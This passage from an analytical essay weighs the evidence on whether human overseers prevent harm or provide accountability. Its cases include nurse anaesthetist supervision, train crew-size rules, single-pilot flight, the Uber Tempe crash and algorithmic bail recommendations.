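In the opt-out states, the share of cases in which an anaesthesiologist and a nurse worked as a team, which is one kind of supervision, fell from 41.7% to 34.7%. It rose slightly in the other states. But more than half of the fall came before any state had opted out. Anaesthesiologists also did more cases alone in the opt-out states and fewer in the others, so the share of patients with an anaesthesiologist involved fell by about five percentage points in both groups.

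### What the death rates can show

The study also compares patients by who gave the anaesthetic. For each group, it reports an odds ratio, which is the group's odds of dying divided by the odds for patients of anaesthesiologists working alone in states that kept the rule. For patients anaesthetised only by nurses in the opt-out states, the ratio was 0.65 before the opt-out and 0.69 after, a rise of 6% that was not statistically significant.

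About 26,900 of the hospitalisations took place after a state had opted out, and roughly 6,000 of those would have been nurse-only. At a death rate of about 2%, researchers would need 78,000 cases in each group to detect a 10% rise in that rate, according to the sample-size shortcut given earlier. With 6,000, they could reliably detect only a rise of about a third or more. Most deaths after surgery are also unrelated to the anaesthetic, which makes any effect of supervision even harder to detect.

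Even in states that kept the rule, the nurse-only patients had 10% lower odds of dying than the reference group. Medicare still required a doctor to supervise those nurses, so the comparison is between having and not having an anaesthesiologist, and it doesn't show that patients were safer without supervision. Billing claims did not record what the surgeon did, and according to Dulisse and Cromwell, surgeons largely defer to whoever gives the anaesthetic.

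The anaesthesiologists also had harder cases. Their operations scored about a point higher on average on a complexity scale used for billing, and each point was associated with a 7% higher risk of death. Dulisse and Cromwell adjusted for this score and for age, sex and race, but their data lacked the standard rating of how ill a patient is before surgery. If hospitals gave the frailer of two hip-replacement patients to the anaesthesiologist, the adjustment would not account for that.

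The study is reasonable evidence that the opt-outs did little harm in their first few years, since they hardly changed who gave the anaesthetics. It is weak evidence about supervision itself, although its title suggests otherwise. The nurse anaesthetists' professional association paid for the study, which is a reason to read its recommendation carefully, but the article also includes the staffing figures that undermine that recommendation.

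### The dispute since 2010

Anaesthesiologists had opposed the change from the start, arguing that they give better care. *Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion*, a British review that draws lessons from the American dispute, finds the later evidence contradictory. Some studies report higher mortality when no anaesthesiologist directs the care, and others report no difference. According to the review, the true effect is almost impossible to establish because researchers can't adjust properly for how ill the patients were.

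The opt-outs may also have changed who had surgery. *Assessing the impact of state “opt-out” policy* notes that most of the states gave better access to anaesthesia as their main reason for opting out. If a rural hospital could offer an operation only because the supervision rule no longer applied, some of its patients would otherwise have had to travel a long way or go without the operation. A comparison of death rates would count a death at that hospital against the opt-out, but would leave out the harm that patients would have suffered if they had gone untreated.

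By July 2026, 27 states and Guam had opted out, according to the *Fact Sheet Concerning State Opt-Outs And November 13, 2001 CMS Rule* (2026) from AANA, the association that funded the 2010 study. Vermont and Ohio were the latest. Hospitals in all of these states may still require supervision, so the count is a poor measure of how many nurses work without it. The federal government promised in 2001 to compare outcomes in states that did and did not opt out, but AANA says that, as far as it knows, the comparison has never begun.

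The later opt-outs could support a better study. Utah and Wyoming lifted the requirement only for small or rural hospitals, so researchers could compare those hospitals with larger ones in the same state and with small hospitals in other states. They would need to find hospitals that changed their staffing and record whether the surgeon meaningfully supervised.

### How many operations one doctor covers

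Supervision also varies where no rule has changed. An anaesthesiologist may supervise one operation or several at once, and each patient gets less attention as the number rises. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* covers 578,815 adults who had major surgery. The researchers grouped the operations by how many the anaesthesiologist was supervising at once, matched patients with similar recorded characteristics, and counted deaths within 30 days together with six kinds of serious complication.

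| Operations covered at once | Patients | Death or serious complication |
|---|---|---|
| One to two | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| Two to three | 216,193 | About 5.3% |
| Three to four | 67,010 | 5.75% |

2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* reports a 4% relative increase for that group, and the middle figure comes from that increase. The remaining 48,555 patients had an anaesthesiologist covering only their operation.

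If having each anaesthesiologist supervise more operations at once caused the whole difference between 5.06% and 5.75%, it harmed about one patient in 145. Avoiding that harm would take about 67 anaesthesiologists for every 100 simultaneous operations, at an average of 1.5 operations each, instead of about 29 at 3.5 each.

The difference may have other causes, though. An anaesthesiologist is likely to cover four operations when the hospital is short of staff, and the surgeons and ward nurses may be overworked on those days too. Suppose the complication rate is three percentage points higher on short-staffed days, whoever supervises the anaesthetic. If 40% of the operations in the busiest group took place on those days, compared with 17% in the one-to-two group, that alone would produce the whole gap. Matching removes the problem only if the records contain something that identifies short-staffed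 days.

Confounding could also hide some of the harm. A sensible manager would avoid giving a doctor four difficult patients at once, so the patients in the busiest group may have been healthier than their records suggest. The steady increase from one group to the next could reflect a real effect of supervision, but it could equally reflect busier hospitals in each successive group. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, acknowledges in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that the finding needs replication.

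This result is consistent with the 2010 study. The opt-outs changed the rule but changed practice little, while in the staffing study practice varied a great deal under whatever rules applied. That makes the staffing study more informative about supervision, despite its confounding. But every patient in it had a supervising anaesthesiologist, so it can't show what would happen without one. A mandate that requires a supervisor but doesn't limit how many cases they cover could leave patients with the least supervision shown in the table.

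### Two people on a train

Rules on train crew size raise the same question, with even less data. American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. The engineer drives, while the conductor is in charge of the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. The conductor is also an overseer, who may notice the engineer's mistakes or stop the train if the engineer collapses.

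In July 2013, a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety in the United States, then asked an advisory group whether crew size affects safety. The group met five times and could not agree. The agency still proposed a two-person crew rule in 2016, but withdrew it in 2019.

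The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Staffing* (2019) explains the withdrawal. Canadian investigators had found that one person could have applied enough hand brakes to hold the Lac-Mégantic train, and could not conclude that crew size contributed to the accident. The FRA had reviewed 17 years of American accident reports and found no accident involving a one-person crew that a second person would clearly have prevented. The National Transportation Safety Board had investigated many accidents in which both members of a two-person crew made mistakes.

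The agency couldn't compare accident rates either, because nobody had recorded how many miles trains ran with each size of crew. For example, if one-person trains had ten accidents and two-person trains had 1,000, the accident rate for one-person trains would be about twice as high if they ran 0.5% of the miles, but about half as high if they ran 2%.

Studies funded by the railway industry found one-person crews about as safe as larger ones, and cited their widespread use in Europe. But railways choose which trains run with one person. If they choose short trains on quiet lines, those trains should have fewer accidents regardless of how much safety a conductor adds.

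In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the Federal Railroad Administration's withdrawal of its proposed crew-size rule, partly because the agency had also tried to use the withdrawal to override state laws on crew size. The agency began again, and its *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) set a minimum crew of two, with exceptions. The rule describes the benefits in words because the agency still lacked the data to put a value on them.

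### The evidence for the 2024 rule

One of the agency's reasons for requiring conductors was a rise in accidents caused by human error, from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. This is a weak reason for the requirement. The large railways all run their mainline trains with at least two people, so a lack of second crew members is unlikely to explain the rise.

The agency also relied on research into how crews share mental work, and on thousands of comments from the public, more than 98% of them in favour. A former engineer described sounding his horn and bell at a young child on the track, without success. His conductor ran out onto the nose of the engine and warned the child off. Another commenter said an ambulance would have waited far longer at a blocked crossing without a second crew member on the train.

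These accounts are good evidence that a second person can prevent a death, and they describe how, but they don't show how often it happens. People are much less likely to write to a regulator about a journey on which the conductor did nothing useful or distracted the engineer, so the comments overrepresent successful interventions.

Six railways and two trade associations challenged the rule. On 11 August 2026, two of the three judges on an Eleventh Circuit panel upheld it in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*. They held that an agency without statistics may rely on reasoned predictions and public comments, and quoted an earlier ruling that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". The engineers' union, BLET, credited the Trump administration with defending a rule that the previous administration had adopted.

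The dissenting judge, Elizabeth Branch, objected that the FRA had reversed itself on largely the same evidence and had left wages out of the costs. The FRA estimated the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. It counted no extra wages for railways that already used two people, on the grounds that the rule wouldn't affect them.

The rule's benefits also depend on whether the large railways would have kept their conductors anyway. If so, the rule costs them almost nothing and prevents almost no accidents on their trains. If they would have moved to one-person crews, the rule might prevent accidents, but they must also pay every conductor they would have removed. The agency can't combine the low cost from the first case with the safety benefit from the second. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the majority gave the predicted wage costs little weight, partly because the agency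 might approve some one-person crews.

### Why a universal rule is hard to test

If every train must have two people, researchers have no one-person trains for comparison. They could compare accidents before and after 2024, but the large railways had two-person crews in both periods. As with the anaesthesia opt-outs, a change in the rule did not necessarily change practice.

Several states had their own rules on crew size, so researchers could in principle have compared those states with states without them. The 2024 rule is meant to replace the state laws with a single national standard, which would remove that comparison. The comparison may not have shown much, since railways also mostly used two people in states without such laws.

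The exceptions to the two-person crew rule leave some one-person trains to study. Small and regional railways may continue operations that had run with one person for at least two years, and may start new ones that don't carry the most hazardous materials by notifying the agency. Large railways need special approval, and must show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. But we can learn little about other trains from those that qualify. A short train on a quiet branch line runs under very different conditions from a three-mile train carrying chemicals through a city, and the agency will approve only the large-railway operations it already believes are safe.

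Even the number of one-person operations is disputed. According to the Association of American Railroads, a trade group for small railways counts 420 that run with one crew member in the locomotive, while the FRA estimated seven. The two may be counting different things, since a second crew member can work outside the cab. The rule should improve the records somewhat, because railways must now tell the FRA about many of these operations. But it requires annual safety reports only from those with special approval.

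The rule of three described earlier gives an upper limit on the accident rate of a railway that has had no accidents. To be 95% confident that its rate of human-error accidents was below the 2022 average of 1.34 per million train miles, a railway would have to run about 2.2 million miles without such an accident. A small railway whose single train covers 100 miles a day, 250 days a year, would need about 90 years to run that far.

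### One pilot in the cockpit

Airliners have two pilots who check each other's work, and some manufacturers and airlines would like to use fewer. According to FLYER, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on two versions of this idea. In the first, both pilots are on board, but only one is at the controls for part of the flight. In the second, one pilot flies the whole way alone.

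Accident records can't show whether airliners would be as safe with one pilot as with two. Suppose airliners with two pilots have one fatal accident in every five million flights. To show with 95% confidence that a single pilot is no worse, airlines would need 15 million single-pilot flights without a fatal accident. No regulator would allow those flights without prior evidence that they were safe.

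EASA therefore had to rely on risk analysis. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed both versions. According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the research found that current cockpits could not adequately make up for the loss of the second pilot if the first fell ill, became drowsy or made an error that a colleague would have caught. This applied even if the second pilot was away from the controls only during cruise.

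AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the conclusion that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", which is weaker than concluding that flying with one pilot is less safe. The second pilot stays because nobody has shown that removing them would be safe enough, and EASA expects that changing this will take more research and new cockpit technology.

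### Who has to prove what

Regulators in all three fields lacked the same kind of evidence, and their response depended on which side they expected to provide it.

| Decision | What the evidence could not show | What happened as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare, 2001 | That supervising nurse anaesthetists makes patients safer | States may drop the requirement |
| FRA, 2019 | That one-person crews are less safe | Railways choose the size of their crews |
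| FRA, 2024 | That one-person crews are as safe | Two people, unless an exception applies |
| EASA, 2025 | That one pilot is as safe as two | Two pilots stay |

The FRA's two decisions on crew size are the clearest example. The agency's data hardly improved between 2019 and 2024, and it reversed its decision mainly because it changed its mind about what to do without good data. The existence or repeal of a mandate is therefore poor evidence of whether its overseers prevent harm.

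Neither default is always right. Suppose a railway's conductors cost $50 million a year and a derailment in a town would cost $5 billion. The conductors are worth their wages if they prevent one such derailment every 100 years. Accident records could not show in time whether they do, so it can be reasonable to keep the conductors without proof. The case for keeping an overseer is weaker if the overseer is expensive and the worst mistake is cheap to fix.

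The default rule also affects what anyone can learn. If an overseer must stay until somebody proves that removing them is safe, no trains or flights run without one, so nobody can collect the evidence. Companies that are free to remove overseers choose the easiest cases, as Tesla may have done with its monitors in Austin, which makes the results hard to interpret.

A regulator can avoid both problems by relaxing a rule in stages. It could draw lots to decide which hospitals or railway lines go first, and require all of them to report actual staffing as well as accidents. Every site could still end up under the new rule, and until then the sites still under the old rule would provide a fair comparison.

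Even a staged change in crew size would reveal only large effects on rare disasters. Detecting a 10% rise in human-error accidents on the railways would take about 1.2 billion train miles with each size of crew. Trains pass stop signals far more often than they crash, so researchers could learn much sooner whether a second person prevents that mistake. They would then have to judge how many of the passed signals would have led to a crash, much as Waymo did when it replayed its drivers' takeovers.

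## Accountability as a separate purpose, and how to measure it

The regulators who argued over anaesthetists, conductors and pilots wanted to know whether a supervisor or a second person prevents harm. Some laws instead require a person so that someone is accountable when things go wrong. These purposes can be very different, as two hypothetical banks show. Each uses software to decide loan applications, and each bank's software wrongly refuses 100 people.

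At one bank, an officer called Ms Adams signs every decision and never changes any. Her name is on each letter, she has to explain the refusal to any applicant who asks, and the bank can discipline her for a bad one. Applicants can also appeal to her manager. At the other bank, an anonymous reviewer reverses 60 of the 100 wrong refusals before the letters go out. The reviewer gives no reasons and faces no consequences for mistakes, and the bank hears no appeals. Suppose that 30 of the people wrongly refused at Ms Adams's bank appeal, and 20 of them win:

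| | Ms Adams | Anonymous reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals by the software | 100 | 100 |
| Corrected before the letter goes out | 0 | 60 |
| Corrected on appeal | 20 | 0 |
| Never corrected | 80 | 40 |
| Refused applicants who can get an explanation | All | None |

The reviewer's catch rate is 60% and Ms Adams's is zero, so someone about to apply for a loan should prefer the reviewer's bank. Someone who has already been wrongly refused would be better off at Ms Adams's bank. The two purposes also overlap, because appeals at her bank corrected 20 errors she had let through. An audit of her overrides would have missed those corrections.

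### Four parts of accountability

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why lawmakers might want a person involved in an automated decision. The person may correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, or take the liability or blame. They may also slow the system down, keep a job that software would otherwise take, help users deal with the system, or merely show that somebody has done something. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many overseers mainly serve this last purpose. They also note that lawmakers rarely specify which role they want, which makes it impossible to tell whether the overseer has succeeded.

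The reasons that concern accountability can be divided into four parts:

| Part | What the person affected gets | How an overseer can fail to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Somebody identifiable who has to respond | Nobody outside the organisation knows who decided |
| Giving reasons | An explanation they can check and challenge | The overseer makes up a justification for the software's output |
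| Redress | A way to reverse a wrong decision or get compensation | The overseer has no power to change the result |
| Bearing blame | Consequences for whoever was at fault | The consequences fall on somebody who had little control |

People can get redress without a human overseer. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and if nobody replied, it began taking their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The difference suggests that reviewers stopped many false accusations, though they may have handled different kinds of case. According to a news headline that Crootof and colleagues cite, Michigan reversed 44,000 cases and refunded $21 million. This came after years in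 which the people accused had nobody to argue with. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

### The argument for an overseer who prevents little harm

The case for requiring somebody like Ms Adams can be set out in steps:

1. People whom a decision seriously harms are entitled to an answer from somebody responsible for it.
2. Software can't give one. It can't owe anybody compensation, and punishing it would achieve nothing.
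3. If no particular person is responsible, the designers, buyers and managers can each point to the others, and nobody answers.
4. An overseer with the final say is responsible for the decision, so the person harmed knows whom to hold to account.
5. The law should therefore require an overseer for serious decisions, even one who prevents little harm.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Even Elish (2019), one of the best-known critics of how people assign blame for automated systems, accepts in *Moral Crumple Zones* that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable because machines can't be. The third step describes a real problem, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands.

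The fourth step is true of only some overseers. Crootof and colleagues write that an overseer might legitimately be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. But someone with all four will usually catch some of the system's errors, if it makes any. So an overseer who prevents little harm but can still fairly be held responsible is most likely to be found where the system is rarely wrong. If the system makes many errors and the overseer catches none, they are either neglecting the job or unable to do it, and it's unfair to blame them if they are unable. Catch rates therefore matter even to someone who cares only about accountability.

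The earlier steps also don't fully support the conclusion. They show that somebody must answer for the decisions, but that could be the company, which could employ a person to explain decisions and hear complaints. That person would need to look only at the cases people ask about.

Another argument for a human decision-maker is based on dignity. Some European writers hold that letting software make an important decision about a person treats them as an object, however accurate the software is. Counting errors can't refute this view, because it isn't about errors. But a signature from someone who hasn't read the file doesn't seem to show the applicant much respect. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more acceptable, in which the human protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering the person's circumstances or letting them contest the decision.

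### How a required overseer can protect everybody else

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that requiring human oversight can reduce accountability. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. He argues that most evidence shows people can't reliably oversee algorithms in any of these ways. The requirement still reassures lawmakers and the public, so agencies can adopt systems they would otherwise struggle to defend. When a system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee using it.

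His clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system all blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they hadn't chosen to use the system.

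Green says that even a perfect overseer would make it harder for critics to argue that police shouldn't use facial recognition at all. His argument is convincing if critics object to surveillance, since accurate matches don't resolve that objection. But if they object only to the system's mistakes, and the overseer does catch them, the public would be right to feel reassured.

The evidence that oversight requirements lead agencies to adopt bad systems is mostly examples. Green shows officials using human oversight as a defence, but not how many of their systems they would have dropped without it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reviews psychological research that supports part of the mechanism. It finds strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to accept an AI system, partly because they assume somebody can be held accountable. The evidence that the human reduces the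 risks is much more limited.

Elish describes how an overseer can become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. In her account, blaming the human protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They turned off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed human error, although the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down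 the reactor.

The law can also assign blame in advance. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though software now flies most of the journey. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. It gave less prominence to the ice that had blocked the plane's speed sensors. Airbus already knew about this fault and had begun to fix it on other aircraft.

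Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its technicians escaped blame, partly because the machine had indicated that it hadn't delivered the dose. The accidents also became public only after investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer. Elish's cases are illustrations, so they can't show how common misplaced blame is, but they suggest looking for it in sudden, highly public accidents where the operator was visibly doing something.

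### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across the road. The safety driver was Rafaela Vasquez. The details here come from the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

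The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded its record of her movement. It couldn't predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, even though Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its drivers had reported people doing so. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second. Uber had designed this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard and to let the driver take over. Vasquez looked up only about a second before the crash.

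| | What they could have done | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Watched the road, which would probably have given her time to avoid the crash or make it less severe | A charge of negligent homicide, a guilty plea to endangerment, and three years of supervised probation |
| Uber | Kept the Volvo's own emergency braking on, and checked that its drivers were watching the road | No criminal charge, a settlement with Herzberg's family, and a ban on testing in Arizona |
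| Arizona's transport department | Overseen the testing of automated cars properly | Criticism and recommendations from the NTSB |

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with complacency, along with inadequate oversight by Arizona and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*.

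NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that prosecutors declined to charge Uber. At the sentencing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash a matter of time by not putting a second employee in the car. The authorities said she was streaming a television show on a phone, but her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program that Uber's employees used for work. If her lawyers were right, Uber contributed to the distraction.

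Elish's account fits this case only partly. Vasquez had some control, since an attentive driver would probably have had time to act. But she was one of several parties who might have prevented the death, and the only one prosecutors charged. Tests by Volvo and by a British research centre suggest that the car's original braking system would have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber had turned that system off because its radar might interfere with Uber's own. Days after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that she might seek charges against the driver.

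Green's argument fits the Uber case better than it might appear, because having a safety driver spared the company some scrutiny. That month, Arizona's governor had ordered companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met certain safety conditions. Uber had a person in the car, so it didn't have to. The statement might not have changed much, since the transport department had no process for checking whether it was true.

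The accountability argument for requiring a human overseer is weakest in this case. Of the four parts of accountability, Vasquez provided little except somebody to blame. The NTSB provided the public explanation, but it doesn't assign fault, and its reports can't legally be used in lawsuits for damages. Uber provided the redress by settling quickly with the family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors, by contrast, charged Vasquez two and a half years after the death, and she pleaded guilty nearly three years after that.

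### Making the organisation answer

Green would instead move the burden to the agency that wants to use the algorithm. Under what he calls institutional oversight, the agency must first justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision. If it plans to rely on human overseers, it must also produce evidence that the oversight works, first from laboratory tests on ordinary people and then from tests on the staff who will use the system. The public or an elected body must then approve the plan. One of his models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. If something later went wrong, the argument would be about whether the agency should have adopted the system as well as what the operator did.

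The proposal deals directly with the Detroit case, where the important decision was made long before the arrest. It doesn't help someone who wants to contest a single refusal, and it depends on councillors or citizens being able to understand a technical report. An agency could also use approval to avoid blame, much as Green says agencies now use overseers.

California makes the company responsible for individual driving mistakes too. A driverless car that runs a red light has no driver to ticket, so under the 2026 rules police can send the manufacturer a Notice of AV Noncompliance. The California DMV can also respond to safety problems by limiting how many cars a company runs, where and how fast they drive, and in what weather. These measures apply to the people who can change the software, while a fine for a safety driver doesn't. They also show that the law can name a responsible party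 without putting a person in the car, which offers another solution to the third step of the argument above.

The NTSB made similar recommendations after the Tempe crash. Its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists proposals for federal regulators to require and evaluate safety reports before companies test on public roads, and for states to require an application with a detailed plan.

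Defenders of individual overseers can reply that a large company may treat penalties as a cost of doing business, while a person whose name is on the decision has something to lose. They can add that complaints procedures help only the people who use them. Green himself makes this point about the right to human review after an automated decision, because many people lack the knowledge or money to use it. Both replies are good reasons to give a named person inside the organisation real power, but that person would not have to sign every decision.

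### Whether accountable overseers decide better

An overseer who expects to answer for mistakes might check more carefully, so accountability might also prevent harm. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2000. Participants who had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This supports Ms Adams's bank in principle, but the experimenters could see the mistakes that participants answered for, while some mistakes in real work are never discovered.

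In bail decisions, because of the selective labels problem, people can blame a judge for releasing somebody who then commits a crime, but not for jailing somebody who would have behaved well. A judge who worries about blame therefore has a reason to detain too many people.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. More people spent time in jail with little benefit to the public, because the number of defendants who missed court or offended changed little. Elections are only one form of accountability, and voters probably notice a released defendant's crime much more than a needless detention. Judges might respond differently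 if a court reviewed a random sample of their decisions, including detentions.

A recommendation can also take some of the blame away from the judge. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied Kentucky, where judges could already see each defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The predictions stayed the same, and high-risk cases got no recommendation of this kind, so Albright could compare how the two groups changed. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in the low- and moderate-risk cases.

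Some of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the predictions, because the new policy also required them to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that judges had been using it in about 80% of cases before the change. After allowing for the other 20%, she found that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. She also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges had little need of an algorithm to identify these people as low-risk, but lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points.

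Albright's explanation is that judges suffer less for a mistake when they were following a recommendation, because whoever designed it takes some of the blame. The results fit this explanation, and they count against the idea that judges were only responding to new information about risk. But she didn't observe blame directly, and the judges may instead have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted, or used it to save themselves the effort of deciding. If Albright is right, blame in Kentucky moved from the human to the algorithm, the opposite of what Elish describes. Whether this shift was good depends on whether the judges had been too strict before.

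*Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, describes how Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested a different interaction, between people's willingness to use an algorithm and the accuracy of the result. In the 2021 experiment, 292 students predicted how well other people had done in a maths test, and chose whether to take advice from a statistical model or from people. The researchers made the two kinds of advice almost identical. When participants had to accept the advice unchanged, 66% chose the model. When they could adjust it, the share rose by seven percentage points, and they felt more confident in their answers.

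Participants' adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average. Participants were less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and when they did, they changed it by less. The chance to intervene made the model more popular without making it safer, which is roughly what Green fears. However, the participants were students with little information beyond a short profile, and the choice was between a model and equally good human advice. An experienced official with a full file might correct more of the large errors, as call workers did with faulty child-welfare scores in Allegheny County.

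### How to measure accountability

An organisation that employs an overseer for accountability should measure accountability directly, using a sample of harmful decisions found through an audit rather than through complaints.

For each harm in the sample, an auditor can check whether the person affected could find out who was responsible, and whether that party accepted responsibility within a fixed time, such as 90 days. The measure is the share of harms that meet both conditions. A harm shouldn't count as meeting them if a letter names someone responsible but that person replies that the computer made the decision.

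An overseer's reasons can be polite and well written but have nothing to do with the decision. To test for this, an auditor could give readers a set of files with the decisions removed, and give half the readers the overseer's reasons as well. If those readers are no better than the others at predicting what the overseer would decide in similar cases, the reasons probably don't explain much. Another test could use planted errors. For example, a bank could send volunteers refusal letters based on a misread income and count how many find the mistake from the explanation.

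**The success and speed of appeals.** The share of appeals that succeed is easy to publish and easy to misread. At Ms Adams's bank, 30 wrongly refused applicants appealed and 20 won. If ten people whom the software had rightly refused also appealed and lost, the bank could report that half its appeals succeed. A better measure is the share of all wrong decisions that appeals correct:

Redress rate = share of wrong decisions that people appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

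For the bank, that is 30% × 67%, or 20%. Speed should also be measured across everyone the bank wrongly refused, because a successful appeal might take only a week, but most of those people never get a correction.

**Whether blame matches control.** This is the hardest part to measure. For each party, a panel could estimate how much the chance of harm would have fallen if that party had acted reasonably with the information and time available. Suppose the estimates for a made-up crash are 60% for the safety driver, 80% for the company and 20% for the regulator. They add up to more than 100% because any of several actions could have prevented the crash, so the panel divides each by the total to get shares of control. It then estimates how the consequences were shared:

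| | Share of control | Share of consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | 37.5% | 75% |
| Company | 50% | 25% |
| Regulator | 12.5% | 0% |

Mismatch = ½ × the sum of the differences between the two columns, ignoring signs

Here the mismatch is 37.5%, the share of blame that would have to move from the driver to the others. The figure is rough because panels will disagree about how to compare probation with a financial settlement, and because knowing how a case ended makes it seem more preventable than it was. The measure would be more useful for comparing many incidents in one industry than for judging a single crash.

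The system's design can help the panel estimate how much control the person had. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who can only accept or stop what a machine does, people who make one choice at the end, and people who work back and forth with it. For example, a driver might accept or ignore a route, pick one of several routes, or answer a series of questions that shape the route. More involvement gives the person more influence but makes the result harder to predict and explain. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law should account for these differences to avoid making the human a scapegoat.

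As with errors, the quantity to measure is the difference the overseer makes. If the bank replaced Ms Adams with a complaints desk and just as many people appealed and won, she would be adding nothing to redress. But she may be adding a good deal if people are more willing to challenge a decision when they know who made it. The bank could test this by putting her name on a random half of the refusal letters and the desk's telephone number on the rest.
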